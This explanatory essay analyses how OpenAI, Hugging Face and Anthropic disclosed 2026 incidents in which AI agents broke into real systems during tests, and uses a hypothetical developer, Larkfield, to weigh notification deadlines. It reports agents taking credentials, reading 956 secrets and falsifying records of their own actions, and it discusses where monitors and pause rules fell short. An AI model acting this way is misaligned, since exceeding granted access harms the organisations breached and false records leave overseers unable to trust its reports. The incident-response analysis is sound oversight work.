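Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to review recent activity on their accounts.

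In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. The advice to replace tokens was also good, because replacing one takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if the risk is small.

The weak point was Hugging Face's speculation about the attacker's model. The company wrote that it didn't know which model was behind the attack, but it offered only two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, in an internal test with reduced safeguards. Larkfield's notice should leave room for explanations nobody has thought of. It can name the software update as a possible cause of the alert, but shouldn't imply that theft is the only alternative.

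### How contact linked the two investigations

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was only concerned about its data and had no reason to suspect its own agents. The alert on 19 July didn't seem related to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

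Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI realised its models were behind the break-in only after it had contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Together, these matches were strong evidence. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of a connection at 10% before it made contact. If the shared credentials were 20 times as likely with a connection as without one, the chance would rise to 69%. If the server name and the outside account then multiplied the odds by another 100, the chance would exceed 99%. Unlike with the shared Yahoo address at Burlington Electric, there are few innocent reasons for the name of an internal OpenAI server to appear in the records of a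 break-in at another company.

Neither company could have made the match from its own records. OpenAI didn't know which credentials Hugging Face had replaced, and Hugging Face couldn't see what the agents had done inside OpenAI.

If Hugging Face had already noticed the server name by 17 July, asking OpenAI about it could have exposed the connection before the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face first noticed the name. Hugging Face had extracted technical traces of the attack but published none of them in its notice. A private question would have been better than publishing the server name, which could have amounted to an accusation.

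Asking another developer whether it has seen the same suspicious activity can be worthwhile even when the evidence is too weak for a formal notice. On Monday, Larkfield puts the chance of theft at 8%, and a confidential notice would have an average net cost of about $8 million, counting leaks and lost trust. Suppose Larkfield asks another developer instead. The chance of a match is 30% if the theft is real and 0.3% if it isn't.

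| Reply | Chance of this reply | Chance of theft afterwards | Larkfield's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 2.7% | 90% | Notify CISA |
| No match | 97.3% | 5.8% | Keep investigating |

A match is unlikely, but asking would have an expected value of about $4.7 million because Larkfield would send a notice only when theft was very likely. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than that, including the risk of a leak. Larkfield can keep that risk low by describing the activity without mentioning weights.

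Phoning a known contact would also be safer than sending the question through an internal messaging system. OpenAI's agents had obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's system, so an intruder in a similar position might be able to read the question.

### What OpenAI announced first

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after the match, although the state laws arguably didn't require it to. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. The Record pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said what data the agents had accessed, for how long, or which software they had exploited.

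OpenAI was right to withhold the software's name at first, because the maker was still working on a fix. OpenAI named the product a week later. Its other omissions seem harder to defend, and OpenAI didn't explain them. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company hadn't explained how its models had worked together or whether its internal controls had failed. Investigators may not have known the answers by then, but OpenAI could have listed the questions it was still working on.

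Some of the wording was also misleading. OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be able to use it. On 28 July, the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The first notice also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The team had found suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect that activity to the break-in.

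In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It didn't name the services, but said it was contacting their owners directly. Withholding the names protected the owners from the confusion that Modal faced. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), after reports that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, Hugging Face amended its account of the incident to explain that only a customer's application on Modal was exposed.

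### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations. The review began two days later, on 23 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

This notice was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published the result on 9 September.

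Anthropic was right not to wait for the larger search. Waiting could have delayed news of the first three incidents by up to six weeks, and the fourth organisation wouldn't have heard any sooner. But a quick search can't rule out other incidents, so a company that discloses early should say what it has searched.

A notice about suspected weight theft could prompt similar searches, but other developers would need more than the words "possible theft" to know what to look for. If Larkfield described the misused credential and the gap in its logs, they could check for the same combination.

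### Whether the agents reached model weights

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several of its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That much access raises the question of whether model weights were exposed.

OpenAI states in the technical report that the activity did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products. It makes no such statement about weights there or in its shorter account. It reports that it moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began to replace the keys that protect them. OpenAI may have wanted to stop anyone from running the model, or may have changed the keys as a precaution, so these steps don't show that the agents had reached the weights.

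The independent investigation by Greenblatt and two METR researchers can't settle the question. They agreed with OpenAI to leave out the extent of the security compromise and everything after 13 July, so the investigation doesn't cover the events of 19 July.

They found false records of what an agent had done in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts, which would affect any later assurance. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors use. Both findings could be right if those logs are different from the records Greenblatt examined. To show that the weights were untouched, OpenAI would need records that the agents couldn't alter.

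OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way. A company that had ruled out access would have good reason to say so, but one that saw no sign of theft might simply not mention the subject.

Anthropic was more direct in October, after researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of its sales, personnel and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the researchers hadn't accessed its model weights. This is a stronger claim than "no evidence of access", which a company can truthfully say without having looked. Outsiders still need to know which records support Anthropic's statement.

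### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of dangerous behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

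Under the new rule, unclear evidence is a reason to stop an evaluation. In June, the evaluation continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The rule could still fail if staff treated an alert as false once they knew its source. The June alert was correct, even though the activity came from OpenAI's own test.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from OpenAI's cloud storage. A short deadline that required a pause by 12:33 might have prevented this. However, the alert came from a conventional security tool, which the rule does not cover, and staff connected it to the evaluation only later, so they might not have known what to pause at 12:33.

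OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation specifically to detect the behaviour it had found, so this is an easier test than a new incident would be.

### Pausing work and notifying outsiders

Under a similar default for notices, a developer that could not rule out a theft by a deadline would have to warn an agency. That would stop Larkfield's lawyers from putting off the decision for three weeks, but a false notice does more harm than a brief, unnecessary pause.

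Suppose pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and would avert $10 million of damage if the alert were real. By the usual formula, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. That is close to OpenAI's rule, under which staff who are 98% sure an alert is false would still pause because they haven't conclusively ruled it out. The developer bears most of the cost of a pause and can restart the work if the alert proves false. A mistaken notice to an agency is harder to reverse, because the agency will remember it and it may leak.

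OpenAI also paused part of its training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and delay as significant. A half-hour deadline makes sense for stopping a test, but a decision to halt training for weeks deserves more thought.

Half an hour is too short a deadline for notices. In the earlier example of 100,000 servers, the monitor raised 1,089 alarms, of which 90 were real. The table compares two deadlines, assuming that staff can rule out 20% of the false alarms in half an hour and 50% in a day. The comparison includes leaks and lost trust, and reduces the benefit of a warning by 2% if it is delayed by a day.

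| Deadline for ruling out a theft | Notices sent | Share that are true | Average result per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 889 | 10% | Loss of $3 million |
| One day | 590 | 15% | Gain of $8 million |

Even the one-day rule would produce about 500 false notices. The time limit for a notice should therefore start when a second piece of evidence makes theft a serious possibility, not at the first alarm. For Larkfield, that would be Wednesday afternoon, when it discovers the misused credential. The company would have to notify CISA by Thursday afternoon unless it had ruled out theft, and with the estimated probability of theft at 47%, it shouldn't wait that long.

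The developer needs a deadline for warning defenders as well as one for pausing work, because a pause can't help with a copy that has already been taken. Larkfield's engineers disconnected the server on Monday, which would stop further copying through it, but defenders still wouldn't know about anything taken over the weekend. In its plan for future incidents, OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause work and who coordinates notices to affected parties, but the published version sets a time limit only for the pause.
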